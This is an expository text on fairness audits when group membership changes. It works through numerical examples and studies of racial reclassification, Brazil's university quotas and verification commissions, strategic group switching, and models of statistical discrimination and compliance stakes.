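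A better test compares each person with themselves at other times, which removed the false link in Gullickson's simulation. When Saperstein and Penner did this, the estimated effect of long-term unemployment on being recorded as white shrank from −0.027 to −0.002. Across several subgroups and both kinds of record, 28 of 32 estimates for unemployment still had the predicted sign, but only 10 were even marginally significant. Hannon and DeFina examined 620 people from the same survey who had been in jail or prison in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?* (2016). Interviewers recorded 61 of them as white less often when they were in custody than before, and another 61 more often.

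The changes were also concentrated among people who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979. Interviewers had no Hispanic category to choose, and 87% of this group had at least one inconsistent entry, compared with 8% of everyone else. Alba, Lindeman and Insolera, the other critics, concluded that non-Hispanic white and Black people show "very little fluidity", according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Former Visiting Scholars Saperstein and Alba in American Journal of Sociology*. Gullickson answers that a change caused by a poor set of categories is not an error. In his view, race has no true value to measure, so an entry is wrong only if it differs from what the person meant to say at that moment.

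There is stronger evidence that successful people stop identifying as Hispanic. Among people who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, Saperstein and Penner found that the odds of still identifying as Hispanic in 2002 were about 36% higher for those who had experienced long-term unemployment and 46% higher for those who had received welfare. A lender that compared its approval rates in 1979 and 2002 could therefore find a growing gap for Hispanic applicants even if it treated applicants the same way in both years.

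### Age and equality over a lifetime

Age differs from race and sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age group. Suppose a bank approves 40% of applicants under 40 and 70% of older ones. At any given time, it fails demographic parity by age. But if these rates never change, everyone who applies at 30 and again at 50 faces a 40% approval rate the first time and a 70% rate the second, whatever year they were born.

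Equality on every date does not guarantee equality over a lifetime either. Suppose a bank approves 30% of applicants of every age until 2030 and 60% of every age afterwards. An audit by age would never find a gap. But someone born in 1970 who applies at ages 30 and 50 has a 30% chance both times, while someone born in 1990 who applies at the same ages has a 30% chance and then a 60% chance.

The lifetime argument for treating ages differently has limits. If the first bank cuts its rate for older applicants to 40% in 2035, people born in 2000 will have had the low rate when young but will never get the high one. People who die early also miss the better years, so a rule that favours older people gives less to any racial group with a shorter average lifespan. A family that needs a home now gains little from a better chance of a mortgage in 20 years.

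Auditors can check for equality at one moment using only current decisions, sorted by age. To check for equality over a lifetime, they have to follow the same people for decades or at least compare generations at the same age, for example by comparing approval rates at age 30 for people born in 1970 and in 1990. Lifetime audits cannot treat disability like age, because many people never become disabled and others are disabled all their lives.

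The choice also affects which age groups to compare. *Identities are not Interchangeable* criticises audits that use arbitrary age bands and notes that the main US law on age discrimination in employment protects only workers aged about 40 and over. The law treats ages unequally on any given date, but everyone who works long enough eventually gains its protection.

### How an audit can allow for movement

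The simplest response is to ask people again which group they belong to. Liebler and colleagues recommend that long-running surveys ask about race in every round. Quaresmini and Primiero (2023), in *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, propose attaching a time to each label and estimating the probability that a label correct at that time is now wrong. Someone must check the labels again after a set period. Their main example is gender, which software often treats as permanent.

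Asking people again which group they belong to costs money, and some will not answer. If the question has changed, the new answers mix real movement with the effect of the wording, as in the 2010 census. Even correct labels do not remove the composition effect, because the membership of each group still changes between dates.

Reporting movers separately reveals the composition effect. In the example where 45% of movers are approved, the auditor would report approval rates of 63.75% for people who stayed in X, 30% for people who stayed in Y and 45% for movers. These rates are the same before and after the move, so the auditor can see that treatment did not change. Separate reporting requires linked records and produces many small groups. With 14 categories, Anders and colleagues had 196 possible pairs of first and second answers. Small groups give unreliable rates and can expose individuals,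 for example if only one employee in a company has changed their recorded gender.

Merging categories reduces movement between groups for Hispanic people if the auditor ignores their answers about race, but increases it for American Indians. When Liebler and colleagues widened the American Indian group to include people of several races and of Hispanic origin, the share of people who were in it both times fell from 53% to 40%. Many people who stop reporting that they are American Indian no longer report it even alongside another race.

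An auditor can also fix each person's group at a stated date. In the example, X then stays at 60% and Y at 30%, so any later change in the rates must come from new decisions. This suits a study of whether a lender's treatment of the same people improves over time, but the labels go out of date and people who arrive later have none. A person who becomes disabled after the chosen date still counts as not disabled, so if the lender then refuses her because of her disability, the audit counts the refusal in the non-disabled group. To detect discrimination in a particular decision, the auditor needs the person's group on the day of that decision.

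## What happens when people choose their group in response to the rule?

Group membership is endogenous when it depends on the decision rule or its results. For example, some people change their recorded group because of how a rule treats it. Other changes, such as growing older or answering a new census question, happen regardless of the rule. A rule that equalises results by treating groups differently gives people a reason to switch, and their switching can undo the equality while the records still show equal results.

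### How switching undoes a quota

A university receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Test scores run evenly from 0 to 100 in group A and from 0 to 60 in group B. The university admits the top 30% of each group, so the cut-off is 70 in A and 42 in B.

In group A, 280 people score between 42 and 70. The university refuses them but would admit them as members of B. Suppose 100 of them, evenly spread across that range, register as B. The university then resets admissions to 30% of each recorded group, which means 270 places for the 900 people in A and 330 for the 1,100 in B. The cut-offs become 73 for A and about 45.5 for B.

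| | Applicants | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded group A | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Recorded group B | 1,100 | 330 | 30% |
| Original group A | 1,000 | 358 | 35.8% |
| Original group B | 1,000 | 242 | 24.2% |

The recorded groups have exactly equal admission rates, but when applicants are counted by original group, A's rate is almost 50% higher than B's. Of the 100 switchers, 88 get places. Without the switching, 58 of these places would have gone to original members of B who scored between 42 and 45.5, and 30 to members of A who stayed in A and scored between 70 and 73. This is more than a composition effect, because the university recalculates its cut-offs and so admits different people.

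Let G₀ be the group a person would register in if nothing depended on their choice, and G₁ the group they register in once the rule applies. The university meets demographic parity for G₁ but misses it by more than 11 percentage points for G₀. An auditor who has only G₁ cannot see the gap for G₀.

After the reset, people in A who score between 45.5 and 73 still have a reason to switch, because they would be admitted in B but not in A. If people could switch freely, switching would continue until 250 members of A, with scores between 52.5 and 77.5, had registered as B. The university would then admit 225 of 750 people in recorded group A and 375 of 1,250 in recorded group B, again 30% of each. Nobody else would gain by switching, because those left in A either have a place already or score too low for either group. By original group, the admission rates would be 47.5% for A and 12.5% for B.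 A single cut-off of 52.5 for everyone would admit the same people, so the quota would affect only which group some people are recorded in.

People usually have some reason not to switch groups. They may be honest, fear discovery or not want to belong to a group that others look down on. How much switching weakens a real quota therefore depends on how many people switch and whether they already had a good claim to belong to the group.

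### Racial quotas in Brazil

In July 2004 the University of Brasília began reserving 20% of its places for applicants who described themselves as black. In *Endogenous Race in Brazil* (2010), Francis and Tannuri-Pianto studied the change using admissions data and their own survey of students. In *Using Brazil's Racial Continuum to Examine the Short-Term Effects of Affirmative Action* (2012), they report that the quotas raised the proportion of black students, and that the applicants who gained places came from poorer families than those who lost them. The quotas therefore changed who got in, since relabelling alone would have admitted the same people.

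The quotas also changed how students described themselves. Brazil's census offers the colour categories branco (white), pardo (brown) and preto (black), and the quotas covered both pardo and preto students. In the published version of *Endogenous Race in Brazil*, Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2013) sorted students into five equal groups by skin tone and compared their answers before and after the quotas. Students in the two darkest groups became less likely to call themselves branco. Those in the second-darkest group became more likely to choose pardo, and those in the darkest group more likely to choose preto.

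Comparing students of the same skin tone is more informative than simply counting those who call themselves black, because the quotas also brought in more dark-skinned students. But it may not remove selection completely. If two applicants look alike and only the one who claims the quota gets in, later students of that skin tone will include more people who call themselves black, even if nobody has changed how they identify.

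Francis-Tan and Tannuri-Pianto, the same two economists, surveyed students who entered before and after the quotas, once during college and again afterwards. They found that the shift from non-black to black categories persisted after college.

According to Zeidan, Almeida and colleagues (2023), all federal universities in Brazil have had to apply quotas by income and race since 2012. The racial quotas raise the share of black students, which quotas by income alone do not. Each state's racial quota depends on the share of its people who identify as preto or pardo, so changes in how people identify can also change the number of reserved places. In the worked example, group B's places likewise rise from 300 to 330 because 100 people joined it.

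### Bans on affirmative action in the United States

Some US states have banned racial preferences in public hiring, contracting and university admissions. If people claim membership in a group for its benefits, fewer should claim it once the benefits end. For Asian Americans, a ban may instead give them more reason to identify as Asian, because affirmative action can put them at a disadvantage.

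Antman and Duncan tested this with answers to the 1990 census and the American Community Survey from 2000 to 2011. Both include separate questions on ancestry and race, so the researchers could see whether people who reported, for example, Italian and Chinese ancestry also described their race as Asian. They compared the change in states that introduced a ban with the change in other states over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences.

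Antman and Duncan (2015), in *Incentives to Identify*, reported that after a ban on affirmative action, multiracial people with Asian ancestry were about 20% more likely to identify as Asian, and those with Black ancestry were about 30% less likely to identify as Black. The result for Black ancestry came from a coding error, which Antman and Duncan (2019) corrected in a comment on the article. Their program missed answers such as "African American" when people gave them as a second ancestry, and counted some people with no Black ancestry as multiracial Black.

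The error affected only 197,050 people, or 0.55% of the sample. But about half of the people in the original multiracial Black category did not belong there, and most of them had listed an Asian ancestry second. After the correction, the share of the category that identified as Black rose from 49% to 91%. The original article estimated that a ban lowered this share by 11 to 16 percentage points. The corrected estimate is that a ban raised it by about 1 to 5 points, and the increase is statistically significant in three of the five age groups.

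Antman and Duncan then added data up to 2017, by which time two more states had introduced bans. After a ban, multiracial children with African ancestry were about 2% to 4% more likely to be identified as Black, although almost none of these estimates was statistically significant. Those with Asian ancestry were 12% to 21% more likely to be identified as Asian. Both effects were largest for people who listed the minority ancestry second, which probably means their minority relatives were more distant.

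The incentive to claim a benefit explains the Asian results but not the Black ones, since multiracial Black people did not stop identifying as Black when the benefits ended. Antman and Duncan suggest that the debate over a ban may strengthen people's sense of identity. Affirmative action may also make it socially harder for people with weaker ties to a group to claim it, and a ban would remove that deterrent. Census answers do not affect anyone's chance of a university place, so these results are weak evidence of how many applicants would tick a different box on an admissions form.

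### Opportunism or a sincere change of identity?

Students in the Brazilian studies may have changed their answers to get a place, since the shift followed the quotas and moved people towards the categories that qualified. *Seeing Race Like a State* (Moraes Silva, Daflon and Giraut, 2023) describes a survey experiment in which people who called themselves pardo had to choose between white and negro, a broader and more political term for black. Only about half chose negro, but the share rose when the questionnaire began by mentioning racial quotas. Black student groups coined the word *afro-conveniência* for people with black ancestors who look white and call themselves black only when it is useful.

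The policy may instead have given people a reason to embrace an identity they had previously avoided. Francis and Tannuri-Pianto report changes among the darker students, whom others may already have treated as black. The new answers also persisted after college, which fits this interpretation, but graduates could still benefit from them because Brazil has extended quotas to graduate programmes and civil service jobs. The share of Brazilians who call themselves pardo in the census had also doubled between 1940 and 2010, before quotas were widespread.

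De Micheli (2020), in *Racial Reclassification and Political Identity Formation*, attributes the recent move towards blackness to the expansion of schooling for poorer Brazilians. He argues that education exposed them to new information, social networks and the labour market, which led many to develop a political identity as black. But Baerlocher, Caldas and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Beyond Appearance*, find that education makes people more likely to describe themselves as white, mainly if their appearance is racially ambiguous. Schooling may therefore change how people identify in different directions, depending on their appearance and on when and where they studied.

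In the worked example, whether the admission rates are equal depends on why the 100 switchers changed groups. If they are opportunists, the original groups are the right ones to compare, and the university admits 35.8% of A and 24.2% of B. If others have always treated them as members of B, and they had registered as A to avoid stigma, the new records are the right ones to use and the admission rates are equal. The university cannot tell from test scores and forms which case is true.

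### What Brazil's verification commissions did

By the early 2010s, black student groups were complaining that white applicants were taking reserved places and demanding checks. Brazil's Supreme Court accepted the use of verification commissions in 2012. A 2016 government directive required them for federal civil service jobs, and a 2018 ruling limited them to considering only the candidate's appearance. The commissions were not compulsory for student admissions, but many universities adopted them.

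Moraes Silva and colleagues searched the websites of federal institutions in 2018 and 2019 and found 35 with permanent commissions for undergraduate applicants, about a third of the total. Only three had one in 2016. By 2020, 34 of the 35 judged applicants by appearance, 31 interviewed them, and 24 filmed the interviews. The institutions could use the recordings if an applicant appealed. Most commissions consisted mainly of professors and administrative staff, and many included researchers on race or members of social movements.

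It proved difficult to standardise how assessors judged appearance. One federal institute gave its assessors a form that listed features such as the shape of the nose, lips and skull, and critics accused it of reviving nineteenth-century eugenics. Interviews brought in considerations other than appearance. One early commission accepted a light-skinned blonde woman as black because she said she had had to straighten her hair to get a sales job. Candidates who know how to talk about racism may therefore do better than others who look the same.

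The Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul introduced a racial heteroidentification commission in 2018. The university called 1,330 applicants who had described themselves as black or brown (Batista and Figueiredo, 2020, *Comissões de heteroidentificação racial para acesso em universidades federais*).

| Result | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Did not attend | 285 |
| Rejected, including after any appeal | 305 |
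| Accepted but did not enrol | 304 |
| Enrolled | 436 |

In 2017, 1,117 students had entered through these places, so the number fell by about 60%. Batista and Figueiredo think the commission was the likely cause and suggest that some of the absent candidates had reconsidered whether they were black. But their figures do not show whether candidates stayed away because they had lied or because they feared rejection. Of the 740 people whom the commission or its appeal panel accepted, 304 did not enrol, partly because of other entry requirements, such as those on income. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of how many people had lied.

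Commissions also accept some switchers and reject some original members. If one checked the 330 people admitted to group B in the worked example, caught 90% of the 88 switchers and wrongly rejected 10% of the 242 original members, it would remove about 79 switchers and 24 original members. Moraes Silva and colleagues consider light-skinned pardo applicants most at risk of wrongful rejection. Some may not apply if they expect a panel to question their identity.

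The commissions judged people by appearance, which replaced self-classification with observed race. This suits a policy meant to compensate for discrimination, but it does not test sincerity, because someone can sincerely identify as pardo and still look white to a panel.

### Why the most able may leave a badly regarded group

People can also switch in the opposite direction, to escape a group's bad reputation. *Group Reputation and the Endogenous Group Formation* (Kim and Loury, 2009) models workers who choose whether to train for a job and whether to change group. Employers cannot observe training directly. They see each worker's group and a test result, which may prove that the worker is trained or untrained, or may be unclear. When the result is unclear, employers give the worker the benefit of the doubt only if enough of the worker's group is trained.

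Suppose getting the job is worth 100 to a worker. The test identifies 40% of trained workers as skilled and 70% of untrained workers as unskilled, and the results for the rest are unclear. Employers hire workers with unclear results if they are in group A but not if they are in group B. A trained worker then always gets the job as a member of A and has a 40% chance as a member of B, so switching from B to A is worth 60. An untrained worker has a 30% chance in A and none in B, so switching is worth 30.

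In this model, the most able workers are those with the lowest training costs. Suppose that training costs 20 for 30% of each group, 50 for another 30% and 80 for the remaining 40%. Suppose also that half the people at each level of ability can change group at a cost of 55, and that switching is too costly for the other half. The table shows the largest possible net gain for a member of B who can switch.

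| Cost of training | Best result in B | Best result after switching to A |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 (trains) | 25 (trains) |
| 50 | 0 (does not train) | −5 (trains) |
| 80 | 0 (does not train) | −25 (does not train) |

Before anyone switches, 60% of A and 30% of B train. The two groups have the same abilities, but employers give A the benefit of the doubt, which makes training more worthwhile for its members. Only the most able people switch. If each group has 1,000 members, 150 trained people move from B to A. Group A then has 750 trained members out of 1,150 (65%), and B has 150 out of 850 (18%). The gap in training rates grows from 30 points to about 48. Employers' low opinion of B becomes more accurate, so they have no reason to revise it.

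*To Be, or Not to Be* (Kim and Loury, 2018) shows that equal group reputations may not last if switching groups is easy enough. Even a small difference attracts able people to the group with the better reputation, which widens the difference. The people left behind are usually worse off, though total welfare can rise. *고정관념과 불평등* ("Stereotypes and Inequality", 2012) suggests using the same mechanism to help former prisoners. A government could offer a demanding programme that would be more worthwhile for people who intend to stay out of crime than for others. Employers could then trust its certificate.

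Kim and Loury illustrate the model with ethnic Koreans in Japan. About 600,000 held Korean nationality, and about 10,000 a year became Japanese citizens. Many of the new citizens conceal their ancestry to avoid prejudice. These figures show that people leave stigmatised groups, but not that the most able are the most likely to leave.

### When would nobody want to switch?

In the job example, workers gain by switching from B to A because the groups have different error rates. The true positive rate is 100% in A and 40% in B, and the false positive rate is 30% in A and zero in B. Multiplying each gap by the value of the job gives the gain from switching, which is 60 for a trained worker and 30 for an untrained worker.

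Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, turn this connection into a theorem. Each person has a private type, such as how hard they find it to repay a loan. They know their type and their group, and choose how to behave. The institution then receives a signal about their behaviour, such as a credit score, and makes a decision. Let V(t, g) be the best result that a person of type t can expect as a member of group g. The rule is envy-free if, for every type t and any two groups g and g′:

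V(t, g) ≥ V(t, g′)

The theorem assumes that there are two possible behaviours and two possible decisions, and that the value of each combination does not depend on a person's group. Under these assumptions, a rule is envy-free if and only if it satisfies error-rate balance.

Suppose a loan is worth v to a particular person who would repay it. Their expected benefit from applying is v times their group's TPR. For someone who would default, the FPR replaces the TPR, and the loan may have a different value. If both rates are equal across groups, nobody can improve their prospects by changing group. If the TPR is higher in A, any member of B who wants the loan and would repay it would do better in A. Similarly, if the FPR differs, people who want the loan and would default would do better in the group with the higher FPR. Envy-freeness therefore requires both rates to be equal.

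The link does not hold when there are three or more possible decisions. Suppose that a small loan is worth half as much to everyone as a large one. A bank could give a small loan to every member of A who would repay, and toss a coin to decide whether each member of B who would repay gets a large loan or none. The expected benefit is the same in both groups, so nobody would switch, but half of those borrowers in B get nothing. The link can also fail if the value of a decision depends on a person's group, for example if a religion forbids its members to pay interest.

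Patty and Penn also define prejudice-freeness, which applies after the decision. Suppose a landlord knows that an applicant got a bank loan. If 80% of borrowers in group A repay and only 50% in group B, the landlord will trust a borrower from B less, and that borrower would rather belong to A, so the rule is not prejudice-free. When there are two possible decisions and being trusted is worth the same in both groups, prejudice-freeness is equivalent to predictive parity. A rule generally cannot be both envy-free and prejudice-free, for the same reason that it cannot satisfy both error-rate balance and predictive parity.

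### What if people know their score before choosing a group?

Patty and Penn's theorem applies to people who don't yet know how they will score. Many applicants do know, because they have already seen their exam results or credit score. If they can also change group without changing their score, someone will envy another group unless the institution makes the same decision at each score regardless of group.

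In the university example, a single cut-off of 52.5 for everyone means that no applicant can gain by switching groups. If each score is the applicant's percentage chance of graduating, this cut-off admits 72% of the people in A who would graduate but only 23% of those in B. The false positive rates are 23% in A and 8% in B. Envy-freeness in this sense therefore does not imply error-rate balance.

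Error-rate balance does not prevent envy either. Suppose that a different test underrates everyone in group B by 10 points:

| | Scores in A | Scores in B |
|---|---|---|
| Would graduate | 50 to 100 | 40 to 90 |
| Would not graduate | 20 to 70 | 10 to 60 |
| Cut-off | 60 | 50 |

If scores are evenly spread within each range, the university admits, in both groups, 80% of the people who would graduate and 20% of those who would not. The rule is envy-free by Patty and Penn's definition because they assume that a person who changes group is scored like a member of the new group. But someone in A who has scored 55 can get a place by registering as B.

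Revealing the scores only after registration would not solve this problem. If people from A keep their own pattern of scores when they register as B, the university will admit all of those who would graduate and 40% of those who would not. Everyone in A who wants a place therefore has a reason to switch. The lower cut-off corrects for an unfair test, but it works only if the university can tell who belongs to B.

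### Comparing criteria based on preferences

Other criteria also use people's preferences to judge separate rules for different groups, but they differ in who makes the comparison and what they compare.

*Envy-Free Classification* (2018) compares individuals and ignores groups. Let h(x) be the chances of each outcome that a rule gives to person x, and u(x, h(x)) the value of those chances to x. For any two people x and x′, the rule must satisfy:

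u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′))

A looser version of the criterion lets a small share of randomly chosen pairs of people violate it by more than a set margin. The criterion makes sense where people want different things, as with advertisements. It is far too strict for university places, because anyone who wants a place and is refused will envy everyone who gets one.

Patty and Penn note that Zafar, Valera and colleagues had already used envy in 2017 to define two criteria for whole groups. Preferred treatment requires each group to do at least as well under its own rule as under another group's. Preferred impact requires each group to do at least as well as it would under parity. The table applies these criteria and the two versions of envy-freeness between groups to the university's original applicants, using admission rate as the measure of a group's benefit.

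| Criterion | Cut-offs of 70 for A and 42 for B | Cut-off of 52.5 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred treatment | Fails: A's rate would rise from 30% to 58% under B's cut-off | Passes |
| Preferred impact | Passes | Fails: B's rate is 12.5%, against 30% under parity |
| Envy-freeness, score unknown | Fails: the FPR is 9% in A and 21% in B | Fails: the TPR is 72% in A and 23% in B |
| Envy-freeness, score known | Fails: 280 people in A would gain by switching | Passes |

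The quota passes only preferred impact, which does not depend on whether anyone would rather switch. Different rules for different groups can pass preferred treatment if they rely on different evidence. Suppose a university judges school-leavers on exam marks and mature applicants on interviews, and admits 40% of each group. Only 25% of school-leavers would pass the interview, and only 15% of mature applicants would get in on their marks, so each group as a whole prefers its own rule.

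Some individuals would still gain by switching. If exam and interview results are unrelated, 15% of school-leavers would fail on their marks but pass the interview. Preferred treatment does not stop them from registering as mature applicants, because it compares group averages, while applicants choose individually how to register. In this case the university can check by asking for a date of birth.

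## What happens when a group's behaviour depends on how the group is treated?

People who stay in their group can still change what they do. A worker may train for a job if employers are likely to notice, and a taxpayer may declare more income if the tax office is good at spotting evasion. These choices change the outcome that a rule tries to predict, so a group's base rate depends partly on the rule. An institution may help to create the differences in base rates that make error-rate balance and predictive parity conflict, and it may be able to remove those differences.

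Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s in work on statistical discrimination, in which decision-makers use group averages to judge people they know little about. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn (2022) distinguish theories following Edmund Phelps, in which the groups differ from the start, from theories following Kenneth Arrow, in which identical groups become different because others expect them to.

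### Beliefs that make themselves true

The best-known model of identical groups comes from Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* It has three steps:

1. Workers decide whether to train for a demanding job. The cost of training varies from person to person but has the same distribution in both groups.
2. As in Kim and Loury's model of people switching groups, employers see each worker's group and a test result but not whether the worker trained. The fewer people in a group they believe have trained, the better the result they require.
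3. A belief lasts if the share of the group that trains in response matches it.

Suppose the job is worth 0.7 to every worker and the cost of training is spread evenly across workers between 0 and 1. The test gives an unclear result for 30% of trained workers and 20% of untrained workers, and the right answer for everyone else. An employer gains 2 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses 3 by giving it to an untrained one. If half of a group's 1,000 workers are trained, 150 trained and 100 untrained workers get unclear results, and employers break even by giving them all the job. Employers therefore give the job to a group's workers with unclear results only if they believe that at least 50% of the group is trained.

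Suppose employers believe this about group A but not about group B. In A, a trained worker always gets the job and an untrained one has a 20% chance, so training is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The 56% of workers whose training costs are below that amount train, so employers are right to trust the group. In B, a trained worker has a 70% chance and an untrained one has none, so training is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This means 49% train, so employers are right to doubt the group.

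The groups originally differ only in what employers believe about them, yet 65% of A and 34% of B get the job. Workers in B and employers would both be better off if employers trusted B as they trust A. But no single employer can bring this about, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

### How a quota can make the beliefs worse

Suppose that 95% of workers belong to group A, and the government requires employers to give the job to the same share of each group. Employers can comply by accepting more people from B or fewer from A. An employer loses 3 by accepting one worker from B who failed the test. To narrow the gap by the same amount by being stricter with A, the employer would have to refuse 19 workers with unclear results, losing about 0.28 on each, or 5.3 in total. Employers therefore keep A's standard unchanged and accept everyone in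 B with an unclear result and some in B who failed.

This gives workers in B less reason to train, because they can now get the job after failing the test. As fewer of them train, employers have to accept more workers who failed the test in order to meet the quota. By Coate and Loury's formulas, the process settles when 44% of B train and employers accept 21% of those who fail.

| | Group A | Group B without the quota | Group B with the quota |
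|---|---|---|---|
| Trained workers who get the job (TPR) | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Untrained workers who get the job (FPR) | 20% | 0% | 37% |
| TPR − FPR | 80 points | 70 points | 63 points |
| Workers who train | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Workers who get the job | 65% | 34% | 65% |
| Job-holders who are trained (PPV) | 86% | 100% | 68% |

The quota achieves demographic parity, but it lowers B's base rate and gives employers more reason for their low opinion of the group. If the government removed the quota, employers would go back to refusing workers in B with unclear results. Under the quota, employers could also believe that 56% of each group trains, but this outcome is unstable. If they thought that slightly fewer than 56% of B had trained, they would accept a few workers in B who failed the test, and the share of B that trains would fall to 44%.

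The result depends on B being a small minority. In this example, A must make up more than about 91% of workers, or employers would find it cheaper to be stricter with A.

Coate and Loury also show when a quota is guaranteed to remove the difference in beliefs. If a stricter standard always reduces the number of people who get the job, two groups can have the same share of jobs only if they face the same standard, and they then train at the same rate. This reasoning fails when a stricter standard leads so many more people to train that more get the job. As a rough guide, a quota should work if the test is a weak indicator of who trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the most encouraging standard. Even then, employers may come to think less of A rather than better of B.

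A rule requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would give both groups the same reason to train. But regulators would need to see everything that employers consider, and an outsider would find it hard to check, for example, whether a university had used the same standard in two tenure decisions.

The government could also pay workers. A bonus of 0.02 on top of the value of the job for workers in B would make training worth 0.72 × 0.7, or 0.504. Just over half of B would train, employers would start giving the group the benefit of the doubt, and the share who train would rise further. The government could then stop the bonus, and 56% would still train. Coate and Loury conclude that it is generally better to pay workers who get good jobs than to pay employers for promoting them. A large enough payment to employers would lead them to promote almost anyone, which would remove the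 reason to train. But if employers never promote a group, no bonus can persuade its members to train, so a quota may be the only way to make progress.

Hu and Chen (2017), in *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market*, describe a model in which a temporary hiring quota makes two groups' reputations gradually converge. Firms must hire the same proportion of each group for workers' first jobs, but later employers see each worker's record and face no quota. People hired under a lower standard must perform well to get their next job, so they still have a reason to make an effort. Training also becomes cheaper for a group as its reputation improves. The result applies to one of several possible equilibria, in which later employers hire only people who consistently work hard.

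### Changing what a decision is worth

In the job example, the share of workers who train depends on the value of the job multiplied by the gap between the true and false positive rates. Penn and Patty generalise this relationship. Let r be the stakes, meaning how much more a favourable decision is worth to someone than an unfavourable one. People choose whether to comply, for instance by paying their taxes, and c is what it costs them. Someone who complies can expect r × TPR − c, and someone who does not can expect r × FPR. A person therefore complies if:

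c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are within this limit. Costs can be negative, because some people prefer to comply anyway.

Suppose that costs in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average cost is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. The rule has a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.25 in both groups, so it satisfies error-rate balance.

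| | Group A | Group B with the same stakes | Group B with higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes (r) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Highest cost at which people comply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| People who comply | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| People who get a favourable decision | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Favourable decisions that are correct (PPV) | 87% | 57% | 87% |

With equal stakes, the predictive values are 87% and 57%. Raising B's stakes to 3 makes its base rate equal to A's, so predictive parity and demographic parity hold along with error-rate balance.

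Penn and Patty prove that, for any two groups, some combination of rule and stakes satisfies both error-rate balance and predictive parity without making either group less likely to comply than it would be without a rule.

The first stage equalises the error rates by randomising some decisions. Suppose a cut-off on the score gives a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in group A, but 0.75 and 0.25 in group B. The institution can match B's rates by approving about 81% of the people in A who score above the cut-off and 19% of those who score below it. This makes decisions about A less accurate and gives people in A less reason to comply. With stakes of 1, the share of A that complies falls from 79% to 69%.

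The second stage sets the stakes so that the same share of each group complies. In the example, the highest cost at which people comply must be 1 higher in B than in A, so B's stakes must exceed A's by 1/(TPR − FPR) = 2. If the rule had a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, the difference would be only 1.25, so less inequality in stakes is needed when the evidence is better.

The theorem shows only that a solution exists. The proof sets the stakes at zero for the group with the higher natural compliance rate, so in this example they are 0 for A and 2 for B. Half of each group would then comply, but the decision would make no difference to anyone in A. Penn and Patty do not recommend this as a policy, and the same method works with positive stakes for A.

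### When unequal stakes are unavoidable

In the example, for any limit on costs, a smaller share of B than of A falls within it, which means that B's cost distribution stochastically dominates A's. Penn and Patty show that in this case equal stakes always leave B with a lower base rate, so a rule that is better than chance, makes some false positives and satisfies error-rate balance cannot also satisfy predictive parity. For such a rule to satisfy both criteria, the stakes must be higher for B.

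Equal stakes can produce equal compliance if the same share of each group has costs below some limit. Suppose costs average 0 in A and 1 in B, with standard deviations of 2 in A and 1 in B. A limit of 2 is one standard deviation above the average in both groups, so 84% of each would comply. With the same error rates as before, the institution can set that limit by using stakes of 4 for everyone.

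If B's average cost is −1 instead, the shares are equal only at a limit of −2. This requires stakes of −4, so the "favourable" decision harms the person who receives it. Only 16% of each group would comply, compared with 50% of A and 84% of B if there were no rule. Penn and Patty exclude such solutions by requiring that a rule not make any group less likely to comply, a criterion they call aligned incentives. Error-rate balance, predictive parity, equal stakes and aligned incentives can all hold at once only if the groups have equal shares at some limit of zero or above.

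### Is it fair to give the same decision different consequences?

Some public policies already do this, such as the means-tested benefits and income-based fines that Penn and Patty mention. But these policies usually depend on a person's own circumstances, whereas the stakes in the model depend on the group's. Someone in A with a cost of 1 finds it as hard to comply as the average member of B, but faces stakes of 1 instead of 3. The 31% of B who would have complied for stakes of 1 also face stakes of 3. An income-based fine may even keep stakes equal, if a rich person has to pay more than a poor one to feel the same loss.

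It also matters whether the institution raises the stakes through rewards or penalties. Because r is the difference between two outcomes, a reward of 3 for compliance and a fine of 3 for non-compliance have the same effect on behaviour in the model, but opposite effects on people's welfare. Suppose the favourable decision means escaping a fine of 1 in A and 3 in B. The average person in A pays 0.40, while the average person in B pays 1.21, about twice what they would pay if their fine were 1. A quarter of the people who comply in each group are wrongly fined, and those in B pay three times as much. The group that finds compliance harder would therefore be worse off under a policy that satisfies error-rate balance, predictive parity and demographic parity.

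Unequal stakes also give people a reason to change groups. Error-rate balance makes a rule envy-free only if the decision is worth the same in every group. Otherwise, people would do better in the group with the larger reward or the smaller fine. An institution that sets stakes by group may therefore have to check who belongs to each.

Under US law, both identical and explicitly different treatment of groups can be illegal. Penn and Patty cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a neutral rule needs justification if it has unequal effects. Patty and Penn's 2022 paper describes *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, after the city discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because using them would have meant promoting no Black candidates.

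An institution could avoid unequal stakes by making it easier for B to comply, for example by paying for training or simplifying forms. If this lowered the cost of complying by 1 for everyone in B, the groups would comply at the same rate with equal stakes. Penn and Patty focus on stakes because institutions can easily change fines and benefits but may be unable to see or change people's compliance costs.

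### Other routes to equal results

Institutions can sometimes achieve error-rate balance without aiming for it. According to Penn and Patty, *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020), by Jung, Kannan and colleagues, shows that a government's crime-minimising rule satisfies error-rate balance if the evidence is equally informative about each group. Compliance rises with TPR − FPR in every group, so the rule that maximises this gap minimises crime in all of them, even if their costs differ. An institution that cared only about making accurate decisions would instead use a stricter cut-off for the group with the lower base rate, as employers do with group B in the job example. The crime-minimising rule does not guarantee predictive parity, however, because groups with different costs still comply at different rates.

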